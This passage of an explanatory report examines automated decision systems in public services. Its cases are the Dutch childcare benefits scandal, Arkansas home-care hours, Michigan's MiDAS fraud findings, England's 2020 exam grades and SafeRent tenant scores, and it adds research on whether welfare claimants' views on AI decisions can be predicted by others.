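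This cause explains the size of the debts. The office was already taking back whole benefits, and stopping them for whole groups of parents, before it had a risk model for choosing whom to check.

### Parents as suspects

In 2013 the tax office set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue people who organised benefit fraud. In practice it often went after parents who used a suspected childcare provider. Officials stopped benefits for a whole group before examining individual parents. They assumed that 80% of the parents were guilty, without figures to support this. In the case called CAF 11, the team investigated a childminding agency and, after talks with prosecutors, concluded that the agency had committed no fraud. The parents still faced the harsh checks. The division also had to earn back €25 million a year for the extra staff it had received, so it had a financial reason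 to keep finding mistakes.

The tax office says that the model did not select these group cases, though investigators sometimes looked up parents' scores to add to a tip. This account deserves some caution, because in 2017 the office told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for checks, and it corrected this only in 2019. But the investigations began with tips about childcare providers, for example from the police or health inspectors, and such tips do not require a model that scores individual applicants.

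Officials could also decide that a debt was due to "intent or gross negligence". A parent without this label could ask for a payment plan that matched her means, and after two years the office would stop actively collecting the rest. With the label, the mother in the example would have to pay €450 a month for 24 months. If she fell behind, the office could seize her car or force the sale of her home, and debt-relief services could turn her away. The government gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. In a sample it later reviewed, 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020, because officials had not recorded good reasons, had no clear evidence or had not explained the decision to the parent. Officials often applied the label because a parent had been late to report that her childcare had ended.

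An internal memo of February 2016 proposed clearing a backlog of 7,000 requests for payment plans by automatically giving the label, without any check, to parents who owed more than €3,000. The Tweede Kamer committee of 2020 could not establish whether the office had done this. Such a rule would have been an automated decision without machine learning, and its effects would have been far worse than those of a high risk score.

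### What happened to the families

All three causes could affect the same family. A high score could trigger a check, a missing receipt could lead to a demand to repay everything, and the label could bring in the bailiffs. Some parents owed around €30,000 for each of several years. Marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of the scandal's victims. Some of these families may have had other problems, so the figure does not show how many removals the debts caused, but debts this large can make other problems worse.

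The 2020 committee concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. Its remit covered the group investigations, the all-or-nothing approach and the label, but not the risk profiles, so it did not judge the algorithm. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, though Rutte stayed on as caretaker. The political scientist Simon Otjes noted in *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* that polls still had Rutte's party on course to gain seats.

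Parliament then ordered a broader inquiry into why the scandal had been possible. In *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and Justice", Tweede Kamer, 2024), Van Nispen's committee criticised parliament for voting for bad laws, and journalists and politicians for egging each other on over fraud. The committee found that several government services had recorded nationality as a risk factor, and warned that another scandal could happen at any moment.

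### Who counts as a victim

The reported number of victims has grown over time. In January 2021 the government planned to compensate an estimated 9,000 families. Many later accounts put the number of parents wrongly treated as fraudsters at about 26,000. By 2026 the state had paid 44,000 people at least €30,000 each in compensation.

The 26,000 is an estimate of how many parents the office wrongly accused, while the 44,000 is the number who met the conditions for compensation, which were deliberately generous. One condition was that the office had stopped a parent's benefit without first sending a letter that gave her the chance to respond. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, from seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reports that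 officials had warned from the start that many of these parents had received letters. Ministers knew that records of the letters existed but did not let compensation staff use them. The Government Audit Service had concluded earlier that year that the records were accurate.

The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not tell how many people it had wrongly compensated without reassessing every file. It said it had decided to believe parents who said they had received no letter because, when the compensation scheme began, people widely assumed that the records were incomplete.

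If NRC's sources are right, at most 24,000 of those compensated were victims, which is close to the old estimate of 26,000, though the match may be a coincidence. A record of a letter shows that a parent had a chance to reply, but not that the office kept her documents, read them fairly or asked for a reasonable sum. Some parents who got a letter may therefore still have suffered from the all-or-nothing rule. But a parent who had a fair chance to respond and really owed the money was not wronged, and at €30,000 each, 20,000 mistaken payments would have cost at least €600 million.

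A separate dispute concerns old debts. In 2021 about 100,000 people, more than twice the number the state has compensated, asked the tax office to pause collection. A third of them owed more than €5,000. Not all the debts came from the scandal, since they include ordinary unpaid tax. The office did not cancel the debts, and interest kept accruing. DutchNews.nl's *Families in tax office scandal “shocked” by repayment demands* reports that when the pause ended, one woman had a few weeks to pay everything at once. The ministry says that it kept people informed through its website and by telephone, and that most have already paid. Pauline Ros, a lawyer for dozens of families, said her clients accepted that they had to pay, but that strict rules on payment plans were putting them under enormous stress again.

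### Whether parents could make themselves heard

Van Huffelen's account of the model's design mentions no parents. Staff and data specialists at the division chose most of the indicators in 2013. That year, the deputy national ombudsman, whose job was to speak up for citizens, questioned the use of nationality. After the division explained the rules, he concluded that they were not intended to discriminate but could have that effect. His warning was accurate, but the nationality indicator stayed in the childcare model for another five years.

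Parents could not challenge their scores, since even the officials handling their files did not know the scores. They could challenge the resulting decisions, but the Venice Commission reported that they could complain only through a call centre, and that staff seem to have had instructions since 2013 not to help them. Objections took far too long, and the official who had made the first decision could influence the outcome. Parents who went to court could win and then lose on appeal, apparently without the judges seeing the office's internal instructions.

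In 2013 and 2014 some parents wrote to Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, about their debts. His officials had told him that demanding full repayment was a very heavy penalty for people who did not know the rules. He focused on a plan to pay childcare providers directly, which the government dropped in 2018. In August 2017 the national ombudsman published a report on 232 families in the CAF 11 case and recommended compensation. Within a month the finance ministry told parliament that it had found no sign of unnecessary harm, an answer that Wiebes later called idiotic. Nobody had shown him a March 2017 memo in which one of the tax office's legal experts admitted mistakes and argued for compensating the parents.

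Parents could therefore complain, but nobody had to act on their complaints until lawyers, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and the members of parliament Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt took up their cases. As with Robodebt, those in charge had much of the information that consultation would have given them. Parents could also have described what it was like to lose a year's benefit over a missing receipt, which might have persuaded a minister who had only read about the problem in memos.

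But involving parents in the design of the model would not have been enough. A panel of parents with a veto over the indicators could have removed nationality in 2013, and fewer foreign parents would have been checked. The panel would have had no say over how Article 26 was interpreted, so the mother who could prove only €1,000 of her €1,200 would still have received a bill for €10,800 if an official had opened her file.

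## Where else have automated decisions harmed people who had no say?

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal both grew out of attempts to recover overpaid benefits. Automated decisions have also harmed people when used to allocate home care, grade students or choose tenants. Some authorities did consult the public. Arkansas invited comments on its home-care rules without making clear how much the rules would change, and England's exam regulator received more than 12,000 responses to a consultation four months before it had to withdraw its grades. Neither Michigan's unemployment agency nor an American tenant-screening company is known to have consulted the people its software assessed.

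### Home care in Arkansas

In Arkansas, attendants paid by Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of help each person needed. The state then merged two programmes into one, called ARChoices, and began to set the hours with an algorithm known as Resource Utilization Groups. The Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs the programme, says the federal Medicaid agency approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

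A nurse still visited to ask questions, but she no longer set the hours of care. Software used about 60 of the answers to sort each person into one of roughly two dozen groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, a 43% cut, although her condition had not improved, as the journalist Colin Lecher reported for The Verge in 2018. Seven recipients who sued Arkansas alleged an average cut of the same size, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. People who sue have usually lost more than most, so the average for the whole programme may have been lower.

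There was a reasonable argument for the change, since two nurses can award different hours to two people with the same needs, while an algorithm gives the same answers the same result. In 2018 the federal agency told the state that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. But a nurse could take account of something the questions missed, and the software could not. The lawsuits also revealed that the vendor had mistakenly used a version of the software that ignored diabetes, and had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. Hundreds of people got the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

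State law required the department to announce the new rule and let the public comment. The department published a notice, but in May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen found that it had not described the specific nature and significance of the change in how the state would assess people. A recipient could have read the notice without realising she had reason to object.

Recipients went to court twice to establish this. In 2016, federal judge D. Price Marshall ruled that the department had not given people adequate notice of the new way of setting hours. The ruling protected more than 7,000 people from arbitrary cuts, according to *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), a statement by the recipients' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas. The department kept using the algorithm, so Legal Aid sued in state court for the seven recipients. Its *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue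 the Legal Fight* (2017) describes their complaint that the department had hidden the algorithm from public input. In February 2017 the court stopped the department from cutting those seven people's hours, and the state Supreme Court upheld the order that November. For everyone else, the algorithm stayed in place until Griffen's ruling, 15 months after the seven won protection. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) put the number of people in the programme at about 8,800.

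The department then asked for an emergency rule that would let it use the algorithm without the usual public comment. Its spokeswoman said that it was unwilling to make thousands of people wait for services "when there was a faster and legal alternative" (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Care-hours algorithm favored*, 2018). Kevin De Liban, the recipients' lawyer, replied that the only emergency was the department's wish to avoid public participation. A week after his first ruling, Griffen again ordered the department to stop and told its lawyers to explain why it was not in contempt of court.

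The court had banned the algorithm and the federal agency would not let nurses take over again, so new applicants might have gone without care. But the department had known about the complaint since January 2017, which, as Tom Masseau of Disability Rights Arkansas pointed out, left ample time for a proper public consultation. The state moved to a different assessment system in 2019.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

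In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. The software compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread them evenly over the 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income.

A woman might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job and correctly claim $300 a week for the other eight. MiDAS would average her earnings over all 13 weeks, so she would appear to have earned $500 in each one, enough to cancel her benefit. She would then seem to owe $2,400. Robodebt would have billed her for that amount, but MiDAS could also find that she had committed fraud.

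It first sent her a questionnaire, which might ask whether she had intentionally given false information. This often went to an online account the claimant had stopped checking when she found work. If she did not reply within ten days, or if the software classified her answers as signs of fraud, it recorded a fraud finding. State law set the penalty at four times the overpayment, so she would owe another $9,600, or $12,000 altogether, plus interest. The state then seized money from people's bank accounts and took part of their wages, according to Michigan Public's *Two people falsely accused of unemployment fraud can take case to Court* (2019).

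Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that its software had made without any human involvement, and reversed 93% of them. It then began reviewing about 28,000 other cases from the same years, including many in which an official had taken some part. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed so far that year. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference in reversal rates does not measure how much the officials helped, but they still let through many false accusations. Michigan Public reports that 40,000 claims in total were wrongly flagged between 2013 and 2015.

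Many people did not learn that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had accused them of fraud until their pay or tax refund shrank, and by then the deadline for an appeal had usually passed. Their lawyers began to see the same pattern in one client after another. In August 2015, while a federal lawsuit was under way, the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. An agreement announced in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) made the new practice binding.

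Compensation took much longer. In a separate class action, the state first argued that the claimants had sued too late, and then that its constitution gave them no right to damages. Neither argument depended on the fraud findings being correct. The claimants argued that the state had violated their right to due process, meaning fair treatment before it took their money. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people in this position can usually sue the state for damages. In *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*, the ACLU of Michigan welcomed the decision as an important precedent.

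Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 people shared a $20 million settlement in January 2024. That is roughly $6,700 each before legal costs, and more than the agency had taken from them. The agency had separately refunded other people. But MiDAS, the agency's automated system, had also searched old claims, and some of the people it accused fell outside the dates the lawsuit covered. In InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, Jennifer Lord, the lawyer who filed the case in 2015, worries that people going back a decade might get nothing.

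### Exam grades in England

The British government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, had to produce grades without them. Schools submitted the grade they thought each student would have got and ranked the students in each subject. These grades would have raised the share of A and A* results at A level, the exams that decide university places, from about 25% to about 38% in a single year. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual to keep results in line with earlier years.

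Ofqual therefore used the teachers' rankings but, for most students, replaced their grades. For each school and subject it calculated what share of students should get each grade:

share = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

Here *c* is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the previous three years. *q* is the share of this year's students expected to get it, judging by the exams they took at 16, and *p* is the same prediction for the earlier students. The last term, *r*, is the proportion of this year's students for whom Ofqual had those exam results.

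Suppose 6 of a school's last 75 history students got an A, or 8%. Based on students' earlier results, Ofqual predicts that 13% of this year's class of 25 will get an A, compared with 8% for the previous classes. It has those earlier results for 80% of this year's class, so it allows the school 8 + 0.8 × (13 − 8) = 12%, or three A grades. The student her teachers ranked fourth gets a B, even if they were sure she deserved an A. At a school with better past results, the same work could have earned her the higher grade.

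Because the formula needed enough students to work, Ofqual accepted teachers' grades when five or fewer students at a school took a subject, and gave those grades some weight in groups of up to about 15. Private schools tend to have small classes, so they gained more from teachers' generous grading. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, where classes are large.

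Ofqual published the results on 13 August. It had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, about 280,000 of them, mostly by one grade. Four days later, after street protests and threats of legal action, it dropped the model and gave every student their teachers' grade unless the calculated one was higher.

Nobody can say how many of the 280,000 grades were wrong, because nobody sat the exams. Ofqual had a good reason to lower grades on average, since accepting teachers' grades favoured students with lenient teachers and devalued earlier students' results. But a formula can get a school's distribution of grades right and still give a particular student the wrong grade. Students can be unlucky in exams too, but those the formula marked down had not sat one and had no chance to do better.

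Ofqual had consulted the public, including students, in April. Most of the roughly 12,000 respondents supported its broad aims, and few objected to keeping standards steady from year to year. But the consultation could not show them which students the method would disadvantage. Ofqual published the full method only on results day, although parliament's education committee had urged it in July to publish it immediately. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts to advise, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society considered too restrictive.

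The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the episode in 2021 and concluded that the staff who built the models had acted with honesty and integrity in a very hard task. It also advised public bodies to test whether the groups a model will affect find it acceptable. Trial results from a few schools in June might have provided such a test. Students and teachers would have quickly noticed that the best student in a weak school could do little to get a top grade.

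### Tenant scores in Massachusetts

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, so a public agency would pay much of her rent. The management company turned her down because of her score from SafeRent, a firm that screens tenants for landlords. She sent references showing she had paid her rent on time for years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

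SafeRent based its scores partly on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored vouchers. According to Louis's lawyers in Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a voucher covers more than 73% of the rent on average, and the agency pays the landlord directly. On a flat at $2,000 a month, the tenant would pay about $540. Her credit history is a poor guide to whether the landlord will receive the other $1,460, because the agency pays it. The lawyers also cited an Urban Institute study that found median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Screening based on credit will therefore tend to reject Black and Hispanic applicants more often, even if the software has no data on race.

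SafeRent's main defence was that it only sent a report, and the landlord decided whether to accept the applicant (Fortune, 2024). SCHUFA, the German credit agency, had made much the same argument about loans. The US Department of Justice backed Louis on this point. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the discrimination claims go ahead, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that landlords relied on the score alone. She dismissed a claim under the state's consumer protection law.

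SafeRent settled the case before trial, agreeing to pay $2.275 million while maintaining that its scores were lawful. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing, so it does not prove that the scores discriminated. The order covers voucher holders in Massachusetts whom landlords refused because of their score since May 2021, and Black and Hispanic voucher holders refused since May 2020. It does not give their number.

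The changes to SafeRent's business may matter more than the settlement money. For five years it must leave its score and any accept-or-decline recommendation out of reports on voucher holders, and landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant does not hold a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). If SafeRent develops a new score for voucher holders, an outside body acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it first. The lawsuit therefore gave tenants, who had no say in the existing score, a limited say in any future one. Landlords can still judge voucher holders in other ways, including by the credit records on which SafeRent based its score.

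A rejected tenant usually cannot tell that she is one of many, because she sees only one refusal from one landlord, who may not tell her why. Students in England could compare their grades on the same morning, and they overturned the model in four days. MiDAS decided cases alone for nearly two years, and Arkansas's algorithm lasted more than two. Problems seem to last longer when people cannot quickly recognise that they share them, and this makes it hard to learn from the cases that became public.

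### What a list of cancelled systems can show

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University published by the charity Carnegie UK, is the widest collection of such cases. It lists 61 cases, gathered from public sources, in which governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused an automated system. About half concerned policing and justice. Others were in welfare, health care, child protection and immigration.

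Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) reports that governments often gave up these systems after community opposition, legal action or investigative journalism. Some systems also failed to do what officials had bought them to do. Affected people therefore influenced many of the 61 systems, though usually after the software had been used on them. Sarah Davidson, Carnegie UK's chief executive, concluded that governments must develop new systems in partnership with the people those systems will affect.

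That may be good advice, but a list of cancelled systems cannot prove it. To know whether partnership prevents harm, researchers would have to compare systems that affected people helped design with similar ones designed without them. The list also leaves out systems that work well, so it cannot show how often automated decisions go wrong.

The list of cancelled systems is also not a fair sample of harmful systems. Suppose there are 200 harmful systems, of which 100 affect people with good lawyers or active campaign groups and 100 affect people with neither. Opponents get 40 of the first group cancelled and 5 of the second. A researcher who studies only the 45 cancelled systems will find organised opposition behind 40 of them, or 89%, and could wrongly conclude that harmful systems are usually opposed and then cancelled. The other 155 are still running, and 95 of those affect people with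 neither lawyers nor campaign groups. The large share of policing systems on the real list may likewise reflect where campaigners and journalists have looked.

The Arkansas, Michigan, England and SafeRent cases have the same bias, since each became well known because somebody fought it and won something. They show how automated decisions can cause harm, but they probably make the harm look easier to stop than it is.

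### Systems in use now

Australia now uses a system that closely resembles the one in Arkansas. Since November 2025, an algorithm has set how much funding older people get for care at home. An assessor visits and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and the software turns the answers into a level of support. The assessor cannot change the result, even if she thinks it is clinically inappropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the responsible department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

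The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes one family's experience. The petitioner's partner has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. Under the old scheme, the partner was on the third of four levels of support. A reassessment put the partner on the third of eight levels, which pays much less, and the couple cannot afford to make up the difference. One case is not enough to tell how often the tool gets people wrong, but this is a result an assessor might want to correct.

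In November 2026 a Senate committee went further than the Ombudsman, who had criticized how officials ran the system, and called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee's interim report blames flawed scoring for severe delays that push older people into hospital before they get help. So far the government has responded with a new review process for exceptional cases, which it expects to open in January 2027. This keeps decisions consistent for most people, which is the usual reason for restricting assessors' discretion. But to use the process, a person has to know that her result is wrong and be well enough to challenge it, whereas an assessor who could override the algorithm could correct the result during the visit.

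The government did consult the public on a draft of the new aged care law. But commenting on a draft law gives older people little influence over how software will weigh their answers, and few people could have guessed the effects before the first results.

A similar tool may soon determine funding for disabled people in Australia. The government plans to use an algorithm in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for their care and equipment, and NDIS (2026) announced in August that parliament had passed new laws for the scheme. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reported in September that nobody had yet validated the algorithm and that the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, had not approved it. There is still time, much more than England's regulator had, to test it on real cases with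 disabled people and show them the results before it affects anyone's funding.

In Britain the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review, in which an agent checks whether a claim is correct. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age who are on low incomes or out of work. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that staff will make all the decisions. Claimants under review may have to send months of bank statements, and the department can stop their payments if they do not cooperate.

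The department has a case for using a model. It created these reviews in 2022, and DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that the department had reviewed more than a million claims and saved over £1 billion by spring 2025. It planned to assign 5,930 full-time staff to the work. Reviews can also find people whom the department pays too little, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. If the reviews will happen anyway, a model that is better at finding incorrect claims will spare some people with correct claims a stressful check. But it could also send most of the checks to a few groups, as the Dutch model did.

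The DWP's earlier use of machine learning gives some reason to worry. The department used a model to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. In December 2024, The Guardian reported on an internal analysis, obtained by the campaign group Public Law Project, which found that the model flagged people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department argued that this was no immediate concern because staff made the final decision. It published a fairness assessment of the model in July 2025, and IMA (2026), the body that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, has since examined how the model affects them.

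In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative member of parliament, asked how many claims machine learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. Lilian Greenwood replied for the government that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Her answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gives none of the figures he asked for. It is consistent with the test, because a review is a check and not a fraud investigation, though it can lead to one.

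At an earlier hearing, Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, promised members of parliament that teams not running the models would analyse them and that the department would publish the analyses, according to The Stack. Peter Schofield, who headed the department, warned at the same hearing that publishing too much could help fraudsters. That is a sensible reason to keep the exact indicators secret but a weak one for withholding how many people a model wrongly picked, because fraudsters could not use that number.

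According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025), the department also promises to tell people when it has made an automated decision about them and how to ask for a human review. A claimant whom the model picks for review may not benefit from this promise, because the department regards the later decision as the official's, and she might never learn why the agent called.

The DWP is not known to have consulted claimants about the new model, but researchers have interviewed them about the reviews. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the scheme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) spoke to 22 people who had been through a review. In September 2026, their university's Administrative Fairness Lab and the Welfare Benefits Unit published a report on how to make reviews fairer. The department now has some evidence of what a review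 is like for a claimant, which it could use before deciding whether to extend the test.

The table compares the four cases that have ended.

| Case | Error | People affected | Consultation | How it was found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care, 2016–18 | Fixed hours for each group ignored individual needs; coding mistakes for diabetes and cerebral palsy | About 8,800 in the programme; hundreds hit by coding mistakes | Public notice that did not explain the change | Recipients lost hours and sued |
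| Michigan's MiDAS, 2013–15 | Spread quarterly wages over every week; treated silence as fraud | About 40,000 claims wrongly flagged | None known | Claimants went to lawyers; the agency then reviewed its cases |
| England's A-level grades, 2020 | Limited students' grades by their school's past results | About 280,000 grades lowered, an unknown share of them wrongly | More than 12,000 responses, before anyone could see the effects | Students compared results on the day |
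| SafeRent tenant scores, from 2020 | Allegedly ignored vouchers and disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants | Voucher holders refused homes in Massachusetts; number unknown | None known | A rejected tenant sued |

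## Can those who design a system guess what affected people would want?

Robodebt's officials already knew that their averages were wrong, so claimants could have told them little about the method. Other designers mean well but do not know what it is like to be subject to their software's decisions. A programmer may not realise, for example, which question on a form people misread. Claimants know such things from experience, and this is often the argument for involving them in design.

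### The argument from knowledge

This argument works only if affected people know something that matters to the design and designers have no easier way to find it out. Most people would accept the first condition. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (2025) criticizes developers for treating people as abstract "data subjects", although much knowledge comes from living through a situation. *Which Humans?* argues that child welfare software can make decisions that harm children if agencies leave caseworkers, foster children and foster families out of its design. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024) reviews earlier workshops and reports that affected people can also help define the problem, select the data and make choices about the model.

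The argument also has a moral version. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a knower, for instance by discounting what they say because of who they are. Dutch officials who assumed that 80% of a group of parents were guilty probably wronged the honest parents in this way. This would have been wrong even if the officials had guessed correctly about everything else, so experiments on guessing can't settle the moral question.

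The practical argument can be tested. Critics say that lived experience lacks scientific rigour as evidence. They have a point, because a mother can reliably describe what losing her benefit was like but not how many other parents lost theirs. Designers can also talk to caseworkers, read surveys or imagine themselves in a claimant's position. If imagination works well enough, a thoughtful designer will learn little from a workshop with claimants.

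### Claimants and everyone else

The main attraction of AI in welfare is speed, but a faster system may wrongly refuse more people. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked benefit claimants and non-claimants how many extra refusals they would accept for a quicker answer, and tested whether each group could predict the other's views.

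In February 2022, researchers surveyed 987 Americans, a sample that matched the country by age, sex and ethnicity. A fifth said they were on welfare. Each participant considered 36 versions of an AI program that would decide a benefit claim. An official would take eight weeks, while the program was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more false rejections. For each version, participants chose a number from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves. The rest took the other group's perspective, with people on welfare answering as people who weren't, and vice versa.

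People who answered for themselves accepted, on average, a false rejection rate 2.4 percentage points higher for each week saved. Among 10,000 people with valid claims, that would mean 240 more wrong refusals so that everyone could get a decision a week sooner. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide in all 36 versions, by 5.9 points on average. The gap was widest, at nearly 13 points, where the program was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate, which is odd if claimants mainly fear mistakes.

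Non-claimants overestimated claimants' answers by 6.4 points. The real gap between the groups was 5.9 points, so non-claimants who tried to think like claimants gave almost the same answers as those who spoke for themselves. Claimants were not much better at the reverse task. They underestimated non-claimants' answers by 4.8 points, moving only about a point away from their own group's view. Both groups in this study seem to have assumed that other people think as they do, which psychologists call false consensus. In an earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), the researchers stated that they had not registered the American study in advance, so its results are exploratory.

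The British study, in September 2022, was a stricter test. Of its 1,462 participants, 48% claimed Universal Credit. The researchers registered their predictions beforehand and paid participants £1.60 plus 3 pence for each guess within five points of the other group's average. The wait with an official was four weeks, compared with eight in the American study, and the AI shortened it by up to three. Participants accepted 5 percentage points more false rejections per week saved, about twice as many as the Americans, perhaps because each week was a larger share of the wait. When the AI was as fast and accurate as an official, they still slightly preferred the official, with an average answer of 45.4.

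Claimants were again less willing to accept the AI, by 5.7 points. Despite the payment, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.7). Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from a correct guess. Non-claimants' guesses therefore accounted for about a quarter of the gap between the groups, and claimants' guesses accounted for most of it.

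Dong and colleagues suggest an explanation from sociology, that people with less power have more reason to learn how the majority thinks than the majority has to learn how they think. They also found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed claimants' preferences better if they had once claimed another benefit, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon. If this is right, an agency cannot solve the problem by hiring programmers who know someone on Universal Credit.

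### What claimants cared less about

In December 2024 the researchers ran a third study, a conjoint experiment with 800 Americans, half of them claimants. Each participant chose between two AI programs 30 times, without the option of a human official. In the scenario, officials took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of valid claims. A program could be up to 50% faster (20 days) and up to 50% more likely to reject someone wrongly (45%). Participants saw these actual figures as well as the percentages. In the earlier studies, participants might have read "5% more false rejections" as either five more in every hundred claims or a twentieth more than before.

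People cared far more about accuracy than about speed. Each percentage point of extra speed raised the chance that people would choose a program by 0.2 points, and each percentage point of extra false rejections lowered it by 1.1 points. Claimants were less sensitive to false rejections than non-claimants. The highest error rate cut the chance that a claimant would choose a program by 58 points, compared with 64 for a non-claimant. Overall, claimants gave errors about 9% less weight.

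Claimants and non-claimants differed most over speed. Halving the wait made a program 11 points more likely to win a claimant's vote and 19 points more likely to win a non-claimant's. Overall, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, even though claimants are the ones waiting for the money. An agency that promotes its software as a way to pay people sooner may therefore be offering claimants something they value less than the public supposes.

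In the third study, both groups misjudged each other. Non-claimants overestimated the importance of speed and accuracy to claimants by roughly 5 to 8 points. Claimants judged the importance of speed to non-claimants about right but underestimated the importance of accuracy by 8 points, an error as large as any the non-claimants made. Non-claimants misjudged claimants in all three studies, but claimants clearly guessed better only in Britain.

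Dong and colleagues suspect that claimants prioritise other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. Their experiment could not show what these are because speed and accuracy were the only features it included.

### How much a few points matter

A gap of five or six points on a scale of 100 is small. In the British study, the answers had a standard deviation of about 29 points when the AI matched the officials. If answers for the other versions had a similar spread and were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen claimant would be more averse to the AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups had the same views. The researchers also searched the answers for clusters of like-minded people, without using claimant status, and found no clear ones.

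Small errors still matter when a decision is close. Suppose claimants would give a program 47 points on average and everyone else 53. A well-meaning minister who imagines herself as a claimant would approve it, even though claimants narrowly prefer an official. A poll of the whole public would be nearly as misleading as the guesses, because in the American sample, where claimants make up a fifth, the overall average is about 4.7 points above the claimants' own.

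A designer could find out what claimants want cheaply, by surveying them. Dong and colleagues learned what claimants thought by paying several hundred of them less than £2 each. Their result is a good reason to ask claimants directly, but it doesn't show that designers need to give claimants a vote or a veto to learn their preferences. The researchers go a little further and recommend involving potential claimants in co-design, or finding technical ways to build those preferences in.

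The people doing the guessing were also members of the public on Prolific, a website for paid research, not programmers or officials. The studies did not include caseworkers or programme managers, who meet claimants and might guess better. They might also guess worse, since, as the researchers note, a technical outlook can lead staff to put too much weight on measures like speed. The team plans to extend the work to vulnerable groups in Denmark, according to the Max Planck Society's press release *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025).

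### Trust in the government, and the right to appeal

British participants also said whether their trust in the government would fall or rise if it replaced officials with each version of the program. The less willing people were to let a version decide, the more trust they expected to lose. The correlation across the versions was 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for non-claimants, where 1 would be a perfect match.

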